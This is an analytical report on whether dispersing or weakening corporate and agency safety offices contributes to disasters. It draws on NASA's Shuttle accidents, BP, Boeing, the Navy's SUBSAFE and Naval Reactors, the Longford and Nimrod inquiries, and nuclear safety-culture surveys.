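The target counts come from the last of four sets of images, in which the second inspector saw no marks on the nine targets. Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors, but the pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as people working alone.

The experiment is also relevant to Boeing's claim in 2019 that everybody had come to depend on the inspector. Cymek's first inspectors knew that someone would check after them, but they did not slacken. They searched a little longer than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But each group had only about 20 people, who worked in a laboratory without a production schedule. Cymek thinks loafing could be greater in real workplaces, where people may feel less observed.

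People may check less carefully when they follow a reliable partner. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct until the last set, where it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those working alone found 4.2. Both groups had uncovered almost all of each board, so the robot's partners probably looked in the right places but paid less attention. The Boeing inspector who checked the signatures for the rivet repair but not the airplane may have made a similar mistake.

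When everyone is responsible for safety, many people have the same duty and it is hard to tell who has done what. That is closer to the autopilot and chemical plant studies than to Cymek's inspection in sequence, and people tend to loaf more under those conditions. A checker who has a separate turn, and whose results others can see, is more likely to add something. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved a company closing its safety office.

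*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that a review of earlier studies found no bystander effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where people may be more likely to act if others are present. In camera footage of public aggression and violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. A refinery worker who sees a fire will probably raise the alarm whether or not there is a safety office. But a scorched O-ring from a Shuttle that has landed safely does not look like an emergency, and each engineer who hears about it can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

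### What the people doing the work lack

Workers who check their own work have a conflict of interest, even when they are honest. Boeing confirmed in a 2019 statement to GeekWire that it wanted self-verification to save time. The person deciding whether the work was good enough would therefore also be under pressure to move on. The machinists' union replied that Boeing had not shown it any studies to justify removing inspections. A program manager faces the same conflict with much more money at stake.

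Workers may also lack specialist skill. Deming thought production workers could learn simple charts in a few days, but he mocked companies that sent a man on an eight-day course and thought they had a quality program. He said statistical work was not a sideline or a part-time job. The same seems true of much safety work. A mechanic can check that a bolt is tight, but predicting what a piece of foam will do to a wing takes a specialist with time and test equipment.

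The hardest part of a safety office's work to replace is comparing results across teams. Deming plotted the defects of 20 workers who did the same job. About 2 percent of their output was defective, and the workers differed no more than chance would produce. A supervisor who saw a few mistakes in one worker's record might have told that worker to be more careful. With all 20 records, the supervisor could see that the fault was in the process, which only managers could change.

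Before the Challenger disaster, NASA needed a similar comparison of O-ring damage across Shuttle flights, and nobody made it. But having a quality department doesn't guarantee that such a comparison gets made. Deming visited a plant whose highly paid quality department recorded how many defective items each worker made, but not how many items each made in total, so it could not calculate a defect rate.

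The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that safety practices on the Shuttle program's "shop floor" were effective. The weakness was in program management, where no person or office was responsible for assessing risks that crossed subsystems. This gap is roughly what one would expect if everyone looks after safety in their own part of the work.

Quality methods also work best when defects are frequent. At a defect rate of 2 percent, a thousand dials will include about 20 bad ones, which is enough to learn from. Disasters are too rare for this, so managers who have seen none may mistake luck for a stable process. A spacecraft with a 1-in-25 chance of being lost on each flight would still have a better than one-in-three chance of completing 24 flights, the number the Shuttle flew before the Challenger disaster.

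### Three arrangements behind one slogan

"Safety is everyone's job" can describe three arrangements. Workers and managers share the duty in all three, but the position of safety specialists differs.

| Arrangement | Where the specialists are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Outside line management | They may know less about the work, and others may rely on them too much |
| Embedded specialists | Inside the teams they check | They may come to depend on the team's manager |
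| Replacement | Nowhere, because workers and managers check themselves | Nobody outside the work can object |

The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, independently checks launches for the U.S. Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from design to launch, run their own analyses and tests, and state in a formal letter whether the vehicle is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a 2.9 percent probability of failure for launches under this system, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The checks may not account for the whole difference, since the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

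Deming himself admired a system of embedded specialists. At the U.S. Census Bureau, statisticians worked in divisions such as housing and agriculture. The head of each division managed them, but a senior statistician had the final say on their statistical work. Their promotion depended on their skill as statisticians, so they had little to gain by defending a division head's preferred method. One weakness was that division heads could accept or reject the statisticians in their divisions. Deming offered no data on how well the system worked, but his admiration for it shows that he wanted experts to have authority of their own.

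In the 1960s, NASA came close to replacing a central safety office with shared responsibility. Its small headquarters office for reliability and quality assurance had disappeared from the organization chart by 1963. For the next few years, contractors and project offices oversaw their own risks in what the Board called a "loose federation". After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices. The Board did not say that an earlier office would have prevented the fire.

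By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA formally had an independent check on safety, and its policy called for safety programs that could "maintain independence". But program managers were responsible for safety, could organize it as they saw fit, and paid for most of the safety staff. The staff were therefore closer to specialists embedded in the programs, but they lacked the central authority that backed Deming's statisticians.

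BP dispersed Amoco's safety staff to its business segments, which also looks like embedding. But unlike the Census Bureau, BP had broken up the central organization that could have supported them.

In 2019, Boeing planned to replace inspections for processes it considered stable and to have critical operations checked independently. The plan was more defensible than the headlines about cutting 900 inspectors suggested, as long as defects were recorded honestly, which the union disputed.

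### A test for the next reorganization

When a company says it is moving safety into the business, the useful questions concern the arrangement after the change.

The authority to stop work should rest with a person or office that has no responsibility for the schedule, and it is worth asking when they last used it. Before the Columbia accident, NASA said any employee could stop the work, which is too vague. Under Boeing's plan, if a job had no second check, the person who could stop it would have been the mechanic who was supposed to finish it.

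Part of the test is who controls the safety staff's pay and promotion. A safety engineer can sit with a project team and still be fairly independent if someone outside the project controls both. NASA's safety staff would have failed this part of the test in 1990 and again in 2003, and a mechanic who verifies his own work fails it by definition.

Someone has to assemble the evidence across teams. They need to receive every team's problem reports, know how much work each team has done, and have time to compare the reports. They also need a way to learn about problems that nobody recorded. BP could have dispersed its specialists and still kept a strong central group to do this.

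A company can probably close its safety office without losing much if other people will do the office's work. But if the manager in charge of the schedule takes over all of that work, nobody is left to check that manager's decisions.

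## Do rebuilt safety functions last?

After a disaster, an organization is more likely to open a new safety office than to close one, but the new office can weaken over time. NASA opened one after Challenger, and within 17 years it had too little money and authority of its own to help Columbia's crew.

Two of the U.S. Navy's safety functions have lasted much longer. Both date from the early decades of nuclear submarines, although one weakened in the 1980s and needed repair. The more recent repairs at NASA, BP and Boeing have worked less well so far.

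### SUBSAFE

The Navy never established exactly why the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, but at least one brazed pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the submarine had about 3,000 such joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new method they were to use only if it did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all.

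SUBSAFE, the program the Navy created in response, divides the work at headquarters among three independent offices. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule and must comply with the safety requirements. A technical authority owns those requirements and decides on waivers through named experts, each accountable for one technical area. A safety and quality office audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including headquarters. Before a submarine goes to sea, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

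The evidence consists of signed records, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who reopens a certified system must create a new record and restore the system to its certified condition. Boeing had a similar rule for its door plugs, but workers did not always follow it.

SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and let it surface if it floods. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Its narrow focus probably makes SUBSAFE easier to defend against cuts, because people know what it is for.

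Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines and crew training must have improved in other ways too, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole difference.

Even so, SUBSAFE needed repair. In 1984 the Navy ordered a thorough review of the program. The next year, 22 years after the program began, it made the safety and quality office independent, as the other two offices were. Audits and failures of SUBSAFE components then led to another review, which became more urgent after Challenger. The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy found this decay through its own checks, whereas NASA discovered similar decay when it lost a Shuttle.

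The Navy now makes staff listen each year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, but training cannot replace engineers. From 1998 the command responsible for SUBSAFE hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress he was still worried about having enough people to oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which the Navy and the Department of Energy run jointly, looks after nuclear propulsion from design to disposal. Its engineers are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office, and its director is the chief safety officer. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told Congress he heard about every safety issue as it happened, with no layers of management to filter the information, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

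This resembles the arrangement that failed in the Shuttle program, where one manager was responsible for both the program and its safety. An important difference is that the fleet, not Naval Reactors, operates the ships. The fleet must stay within limits that an independent division of Naval Reactors sets, so an admiral who wants a ship at sea cannot relax them. Naval Reactors also keeps technical and funding authority in safety matters away from program managers. But it still judges designs it is responsible for producing, so its check on those is less independent.

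The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years under a 1982 executive order that Congress later made law. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, which makes it harder for a newcomer to drop one as pointless. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, Naval Reactors expects managers to look for objections themselves.

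Between 1996 and 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. The Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

NASA knew before the Columbia accident that it could learn from the Navy. The two began comparing their safety practices in the summer of 2002 and finished an interim report on SUBSAFE that December. Forty Navy staff were at Kennedy Space Center for briefings the week Columbia launched. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), which covers Naval Reactors, came out five months after the accident.

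### The Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation, which has checked launches for the U.S. Air Force for decades, is independent of the Air Force's launch programs because it is a separate organization. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its engineers worked closely with the launch programs, but the Board considered them free from cost and schedule pressure. The corporation was not independent of the Air Force as a whole, because supporting the Air Force was its main business.

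The corporation's failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches, is hard to interpret. The two groups' rockets and budgets may have differed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also took both rates from a 2002 forum briefing bearing the Aerospace Corporation's own name, and did not say how many launches they covered. A rate of 2.9 percent could mean one failure in 34 launches, in which case a second failure would have doubled it.

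### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to copy the main features of these programs. It recommended a technical authority that would control waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In October 2003 the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, warned Congress that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or 18 months, SpaceRef reported. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the hearing, thought NASA's first plans fell well short.

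NASA eventually gave technical authority to engineering, safety and medical staff who work with the programs but do not answer to program managers when they use that authority. In 2003 it also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses, a capability safety staff lacked when foam hit Columbia's wing.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and all the crews came home. This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because NASA had lost two Shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely even without any improvement in safety.

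A harder test came in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters and briefly lost some control near the International Space Station. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts returned later in another spacecraft. That was a more cautious decision than any NASA made about Columbia. But NASA did not declare a mishap or even a close call at the time. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety committee, called this "a diffusion of safety accountability", according to SpaceQ's *NASA Faces Structural and Budgetary Challenges in Low Earth Orbit*. The panel also thought buying Starliner flights as a service had made NASA less willing to press Boeing on safety. NASA had similarly weakened its oversight of the Shuttle in the 1990s, when it handed much of the work to a contractor.

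In 2025 the White House proposed deep cuts to NASA that would have reduced the technical authority's budget by a much larger percentage than the agency's overall budget. The table combines figures from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) and the *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Request for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency Technical Authority | $196.1 million | $69.6 million | −65% |
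| NASA in total | $24,877 million | $18,809 million | −24% |
| Exploration, including the Moon program | $7,648 million | $8,313 million | +9% |

The plan would have "significantly" reduced NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and the program that independently checks software. It would also have given more money to exploration, where the agency was preparing some of its riskiest flights.

Congress rejected most of this. In January 2026 it cut NASA's total budget by only 1.6 percent, although that figure does not show how much the technical authority got. But NASA had started acting on the proposal months earlier, according to the House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026). Their report is openly hostile to the White House, and its three case studies concern other parts of NASA, but it quotes internal e-mails about a project that NASA began shutting down because the request included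 no money for it. In July 2025, NASA employees published a formal dissent that objected to changes in the technical authority, among other things, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *One Fifth of NASA's Workforce Take Voluntary Departure Options*.

NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, and GAO found that the losses had affected 25 of the agency's 36 major projects. The program building the Artemis Moon rocket lost 20 percent of its civil servants, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon*. These figures do not show how many of those who left worked on safety.

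Some checks on NASA still work. Since Columbia, the law has required the advisory panel to report every year on NASA's compliance with the Board's recommendations, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. In its report for 2025, the panel said NASA could not carry out the planned Artemis III Moon landing with appropriate margins of safety. Two days later, NASA announced major changes to the program, and Artemis III is now a test flight before a landing attempt on Artemis IV. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, suggested the timing was a coincidence. According to NASA, he has also classified the Starliner flight as the most serious type of mishap and announced plans to bring contractors' work back into the agency.

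The safety system NASA built after Columbia has lasted more than 20 years, longer than the one it built after Challenger. Its funding was separate from the programs' budgets, which protected it from program managers, but it had much less protection from the White House.

### BP after Texas City

BP's effort to rebuild its safety functions covered only part of the company. After the Texas City explosion, the Baker panel reviewed safety at BP's five U.S. refineries, and BP let a former panel member monitor its progress there for five years. During that period, in October 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the U.S. workplace safety regulator, proposed an $87 million fine, much of it for hazards at Texas City that BP had agreed to fix. BP contested the fine but later agreed to pay $50.6 million.

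On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were aboard that day, partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury. BP's managers at Texas City had also been proud of their injury rate.

Five years after the Texas City explosion, BP still had no central safety organization strong enough to apply the lesson from its refineries to its rigs. It created one after the Deepwater Horizon spill, with the power to intervene in any of its businesses. The spill does not prove that BP had failed to fix safety at its refineries, because a different division drilled the well, and Transocean and other contractors also made mistakes.

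Regulators have also left a gap in the rules on organizational change. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations after the Texas City explosion, and only one was still open 20 years later (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). It asks OSHA to require companies to review how organizational changes, such as cuts and mergers, would affect safety before making them.

### Boeing after the MAX

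Boeing announced a product safety organization in September 2019 and put Beth Pasztor, the head of safety in its airliner division, in charge. She reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board of directors, so she could reach the board without going through management. Her staff investigated anonymous safety complaints and cases of undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit that approves designs for the FAA from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the unit's employees an ombudsperson.

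Boeing was late to adopt a formal safety management system. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected such a system to bring only small benefits, because its existing processes worked well. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, it promised to adopt one, and the FAA accepted the airliner division's system in 2020.

Congress then ordered an outside review. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, draws on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that the reorganization had made it harder to retaliate against the FAA's representatives at Boeing, but that managers could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

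Other employees also had reason to be careful. The manager who set a team's pay could end up investigating a safety report from that team. Many employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the report. The new organization at the top could therefore miss problems that employees had raised with their managers. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022.

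Boeing employees in many kinds of jobs told the FAA panel that they doubted the new system would last, and some FAA staff had similar doubts. Boeing also kept changing the documents, which probably added to the doubts. One revision of the main safety manual listed only "Major Rewrite" as the explanation for its changes.

The panel also described an earlier loss of influence among Boeing's specialists in how pilots use a cockpit. When the company developed the 757 and 767, these specialists worked closely together in Seattle and set the standard for the industry. Reorganizations, decentralization, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters then eroded their influence. Boeing told the panel it was rebuilding this expertise.

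The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan, but after the door plug blowout the FAA cut that to 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. By September 2024 the agency had agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It is easier to verify that a recommendation has been completed than that an engineer now feels safe delaying an airplane. The NTSB found that the safety system had not fully reached the 737 production line, which suggests that Boeing's repair was still incomplete rather than that it had been strong and then weakened.

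### What the durable ones share

The programs that lasted kept safety decisions away from managers responsible for budgets and deadlines. In both Navy programs, the people responsible for the requirements also decide whether to waive them. The Aerospace Corporation has its own staff and laboratories, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought SUBSAFE was fairly well shielded from budget pressure.

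Long tenure and legal backing are less common. Naval Reactors is the only one of the three for which the Board mentioned a long minimum term, and the only one whose leadership arrangements clearly have the force of law. SUBSAFE began with a Navy letter and works through a manual and the Navy's contracts. Long tenure and legal backing may matter most when the pressure comes from above the agency, as it did at NASA in 2025, but one program is too little evidence to show this.

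The evidence from all three is thin. Because the Board chose programs with good records, it did not look for any that had separate funding and control of waivers but failed anyway. Two of the three belong to the same navy, and SUBSAFE borrowed some of its ideas from Naval Reactors, so they are not fully independent cases. The Navy can also make its contractors follow its rules and does not have to compete to sell submarines, so Boeing and BP could copy these programs' structure and still face pressures that the Navy does not.

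## Did weaker safety functions cause the disasters?

Weak safety functions probably made most of these disasters more likely, which is a smaller claim than saying they caused them. The evidence is fairly strong for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and weak for the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout. Two more accidents, at an Australian gas plant in 1998 and aboard a British military aircraft in 2006, help show how much a weakened safety function can explain.

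### Hindsight and the missing companies

Reports of O-ring damage looked less alarming before the Challenger disaster than they do now that we know an O-ring joint destroyed the Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to see the O-ring and foam problems as NASA's engineers had seen them. Every Shuttle mission produced anomalies, and after a flight with a damaged O-ring or lost foam, several flights often went well. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette. The Board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff did not think that about the next launch.

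The Board was also somewhat influenced by hindsight. It wrote that the weakened safety system "had no choice but to ratify" the Shuttle program's view of both problems. Nobody can know that, since a safety officer could have objected and might have won.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also mislead. Suppose 200 companies run dangerous plants and 100 of them weaken their safety offices. Over the next ten years, two of those 100 have a disaster, and so does one of the other 100. Weakening the office would have doubled the risk, although 98 of the companies that did it had no disaster. An investigator who studied only the three disasters would find a weakened office before two of them, but would expect the same result if weakening the office made no difference and two-thirds of all companies had done it.

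The five main cases have this problem. They show that a weakened safety function often precedes a disaster, but not how often safety functions weaken without a disaster following.

### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). His theory concerns technologies that are both complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, even with careful staff. On this view, a safety office can remove some faults, but it cannot foresee every combination of them, and its procedures add some complexity.

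Perrow's theory fits the 737 MAX best of the five cases, because a bad sensor, several alarms, the MCAS software and a confused crew interacted within minutes. It doesn't fit the door plug well, because four missing bolts are a simple fault and the plug took about three months to work loose.

High reliability researchers studied organizations that did risky work under time pressure and yet, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, "in the best cases were nearly error free". Their work suggests that people can manage dangerous technology safely if they organize well, so a safety office with enough experts and standing should be worth its cost. But these researchers also chose their cases by outcome, so a practice they found in safe organizations may be just as common in unsafe ones.

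*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that high reliability theory oversimplifies the engineering, and that some of its advice could therefore lead to accidents. It also argues that Perrow is too pessimistic about what engineers can do. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents. If so, an investigator who looks for organizational faults will nearly always find some, but it is harder to show that the state of the safety office mattered more than the other faults.

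The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins puts more weight on structure than on culture, because he thinks a company's structure largely determines its culture (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). His *Organising for Safety* (2019) argues that campaigns to win employees' "hearts and minds" seldom work, and that decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety. BP fits this description, since it controlled its sites' financial performance centrally but left process safety to the sites, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*. Hopkins would therefore judge a safety office by its power and its place in the company. According to Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), he argues that safety officers have a privileged position in high-reliability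 organizations, while elsewhere managers with other interests drown them out.

NASA's history between the two Shuttle accidents fits this account, but perhaps too easily. NASA changed its structure after Challenger by creating a headquarters safety office. Hopkins could answer that the programs still controlled most of the money, so the part of the structure that mattered had stayed the same. But if he is free to choose which part matters, the theory could explain almost any result.

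Hopkins also drew the opposite conclusion from Perrow's argument. He argued that an accident with many necessary causes gives people many chances to prevent it, because removing any one cause would probably be enough. This is true in hindsight, but before an accident a safety office faces thousands of possible chains of events and does not know which one to break.

### Would an intact office have prevented them?

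In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, Hopkins (2003) counted one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. He warned that this test involves imagining a different past, so it can give only probable answers. The judgments that follow are rough for the same reason.

Texas City is the case where an intact safety office would probably have helped most. Operators overfilled a tower during a startup, and flammable liquid escaped from an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers close to the stack. A strong process safety office would have had years to get the stack replaced or keep the trailers away. Either of these ordinary precautions could have saved most of those lives, even if nobody had predicted the operators' mistakes. The office would still have needed enough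 power to make a refinery manager with a cost target pay for a flare, so prevention seems likely but not certain.

It looks about as likely as not that a strong safety office would have prevented the Challenger disaster. Engineers realized in 1985 that they needed data on how cold affected O-ring erosion, but collecting it had low priority, partly because such cold weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A strong safety office would have had to insist on tests to get the data, and then get a temperature limit into the launch rules. It would have had about a year to do this, and the tests were feasible. The main reason for doubt is Vaughan's finding that people throughout the program sincerely thought the joint was an acceptable risk.

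The chance of preventing the disaster was probably smaller for Columbia, because hardly anyone was worried about foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no record of growing concern like the one booster engineers had left before Challenger. Still, NASA had a chance to act in October 2002, when foam struck a booster. Managers did not class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and they later postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over problems it recognized as dangerous, such as faulty wiring. A safety office that tested the danger by firing foam at a wing panel would very likely have stopped launches again, but someone would first have had to think the test worthwhile.

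Boeing had no strong safety office for the 737 MAX that it could have preserved, so the question is whether creating one would have helped. The office's staff would have had to act on warnings Boeing already had by mid-2016 and have the authority to delay the design. But the FAA let the airplane keep flying while it studied MCAS after the first crash, so even a well-informed reviewer might have approved the design. A strong office would have had a fair chance of preventing both crashes, but it is hard to justify a higher estimate.

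Keeping every inspector would probably not have prevented the door plug blowout, because no record told inspectors that anyone had opened the plug.

### Longford, 1998

In 1992 Esso moved the engineers based near its Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. On 25 September 1998, an explosion at the plant killed two workers, injured eight and interrupted the state's gas supply for about two weeks.

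Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire*, gives the timeline. At 8:19 that morning, pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, and workers could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing through a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C. By 9:30 the exchanger had cooled to around −48°C, a temperature at which steel can become brittle. Workers trying to fix a leak in a neighboring exchanger eventually got the warm oil flowing again, and the cold exchanger cracked at about 12:26.

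An engineer on site would have had four hours to recognize the danger. The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, cite the Royal Commission's view that expert knowledge of the effects of cold was absent that day. One maintenance fitter, who had learned about this danger from the Navy, saw the state of the equipment and left the area just before the explosion. An engineer with the same knowledge would have been in a better position to stop the work.

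Esso denied that moving the engineers had made any difference. It said they could follow the plant's data from Melbourne and that the plant manager was an engineer himself. But the computer system that supplied the data covered only about 30 percent of the instruments in this part of the plant, and the manager was away that day.

Hopkins described a slower effect, in which operators without engineers to supervise them and solve equipment problems got used to running the plant with alarms on. They stopped treating the alarms as significant, and one of them made the valve error that started the accident. If Hopkins is right, moving the engineers contributed both to the first mistake and to the failure to catch the last one. This case provides better evidence than any of the five main cases, although the engineers were plant staff and not a separate safety office.

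The Royal Commission listed different causes. It found that the accident happened because operators had no training in this hazard and no current procedures for it. Its contributing factors included poor supervision and Esso's failure to carry out a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for ways a plant can go wrong. Hopkins attributed the difference to the Commission's task, which included deciding whether breaches of the law had contributed. The Commission called the missing training and procedures the "real causes" because they most directly made Esso liable. Other parties had their own reasons for choosing causes. Esso blamed its operators, insurers blamed Esso, and the main union body stressed weak regulation because it could influence the government but not the company.

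How much cost-cutting contributed is even less certain. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan source, reported that Esso had cut its workforce by 16 percent between 1992 and 1998 and halved its maintenance jobs. But it also quoted the Commission's finding that cost control "may have been a contributing factor". The Commission did not think that maintenance had contributed. Hopkins disagreed, because a faulty valve had gone unrepaired for two weeks. Operators therefore had to work a bypass valve by hand, and someone operated it incorrectly.

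All three gas plants at Longford lost their nearby engineers, but Esso had done the hazard study at two of them and kept postponing it at the third, which exploded. That plant was also the oldest, so one explosion is not enough to tell whether the missing study, the missing engineers or the plant's age mattered most. Hopkins thought stricter regulation would almost certainly have forced Esso to do the study. If so, it might have prevented the explosion even with the engineers in Melbourne.

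### The Nimrod, 2006

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An RAF inquiry concluded that fuel had leaked onto a hot air pipe, according to The Independent's *MoD cost-cutting blamed for Nimrod deaths*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, then led an independent review and published it in October 2009 as the *Nimrod Review*. The government accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations.

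The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* covers the organization. From 2000, the part of the Ministry of Defence that maintained aircraft had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. Meanwhile, the ministry weakened or removed ten features of its system for keeping aircraft safe to fly. For example, it abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and ended full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety also disappeared. In a 1998 review, the Inspectorate had warned of too few staff and declining experience in the Nimrod force, and officials had dismissed that review as "crew-room level, emotive comment".

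Haddon-Cave concluded that organizational failures were a significant cause of the loss. He traced their effect through the leader of the team that managed the Nimrod. The officer had to cut costs, reorganize the team and support two wars. The rules also let him act as his own project engineer, so he was responsible for both the budget and the check on safety. For most of 2002 to 2005 his immediate superiors were not engineers, so they could hardly question his technical decisions.

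In Haddon-Cave's view, the overloaded team gave too little attention to the aircraft's safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The case took nearly four years to prepare, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption could have undermined the work even if the team had been well staffed.

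Two changes came too late to explain the errors in the safety case, which the team finished in March 2005. The ministry removed a senior layer of airworthiness supervision on 1 April 2005, and the office that had analyzed trends across Nimrod bases was wound down at about the same time. These changes may have made it less likely that anyone would find the errors in the 17 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave found it difficult to link any one of the ten changes to a particular effect, but he had no doubt about their combined effect.

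Some checks still existed on paper. In 2003 the team reported that QinetiQ, a defense technology company, would be the independent safety assessor. A 2004 audit called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust", and a 2005 audit was also favorable. In a later speech, published in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave listed the steps toward the fire and ended with "the inevitable happened". Given the favorable audits, that sounds like hindsight. A stronger airworthiness system would probably have improved the odds of finding the fault, but it is hard to say by how much.

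### What surveys of nuclear plants show

Statistical studies have an advantage over inquiries because they can include organizations that had no accident. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analyzed a 2010 survey of workers at 63 nuclear sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States. About 100 randomly chosen people at each site received an invitation, 48 percent of them responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The study compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

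The table gives some of the correlations. A negative number means that sites with better scores had fewer problems, and zero means no linear relationship.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
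| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

Across both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. If culture and performance were unrelated, chance alone would produce about one significant correlation, although some of the measures overlap. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for 7 to 21 percent of the variation between sites. These correlations are moderate and similar to those found in earlier studies of workplace injuries.

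The worker accident rate was the only one of the 11 measures with no significant link to the overall score in either year. This fits what happened at Texas City and Longford, where managers took low injury rates as a sign of safety. Agreement with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" was also nearly useless for telling good sites from bad ones, because almost everyone agreed, including people at the sites with the most problems. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7.

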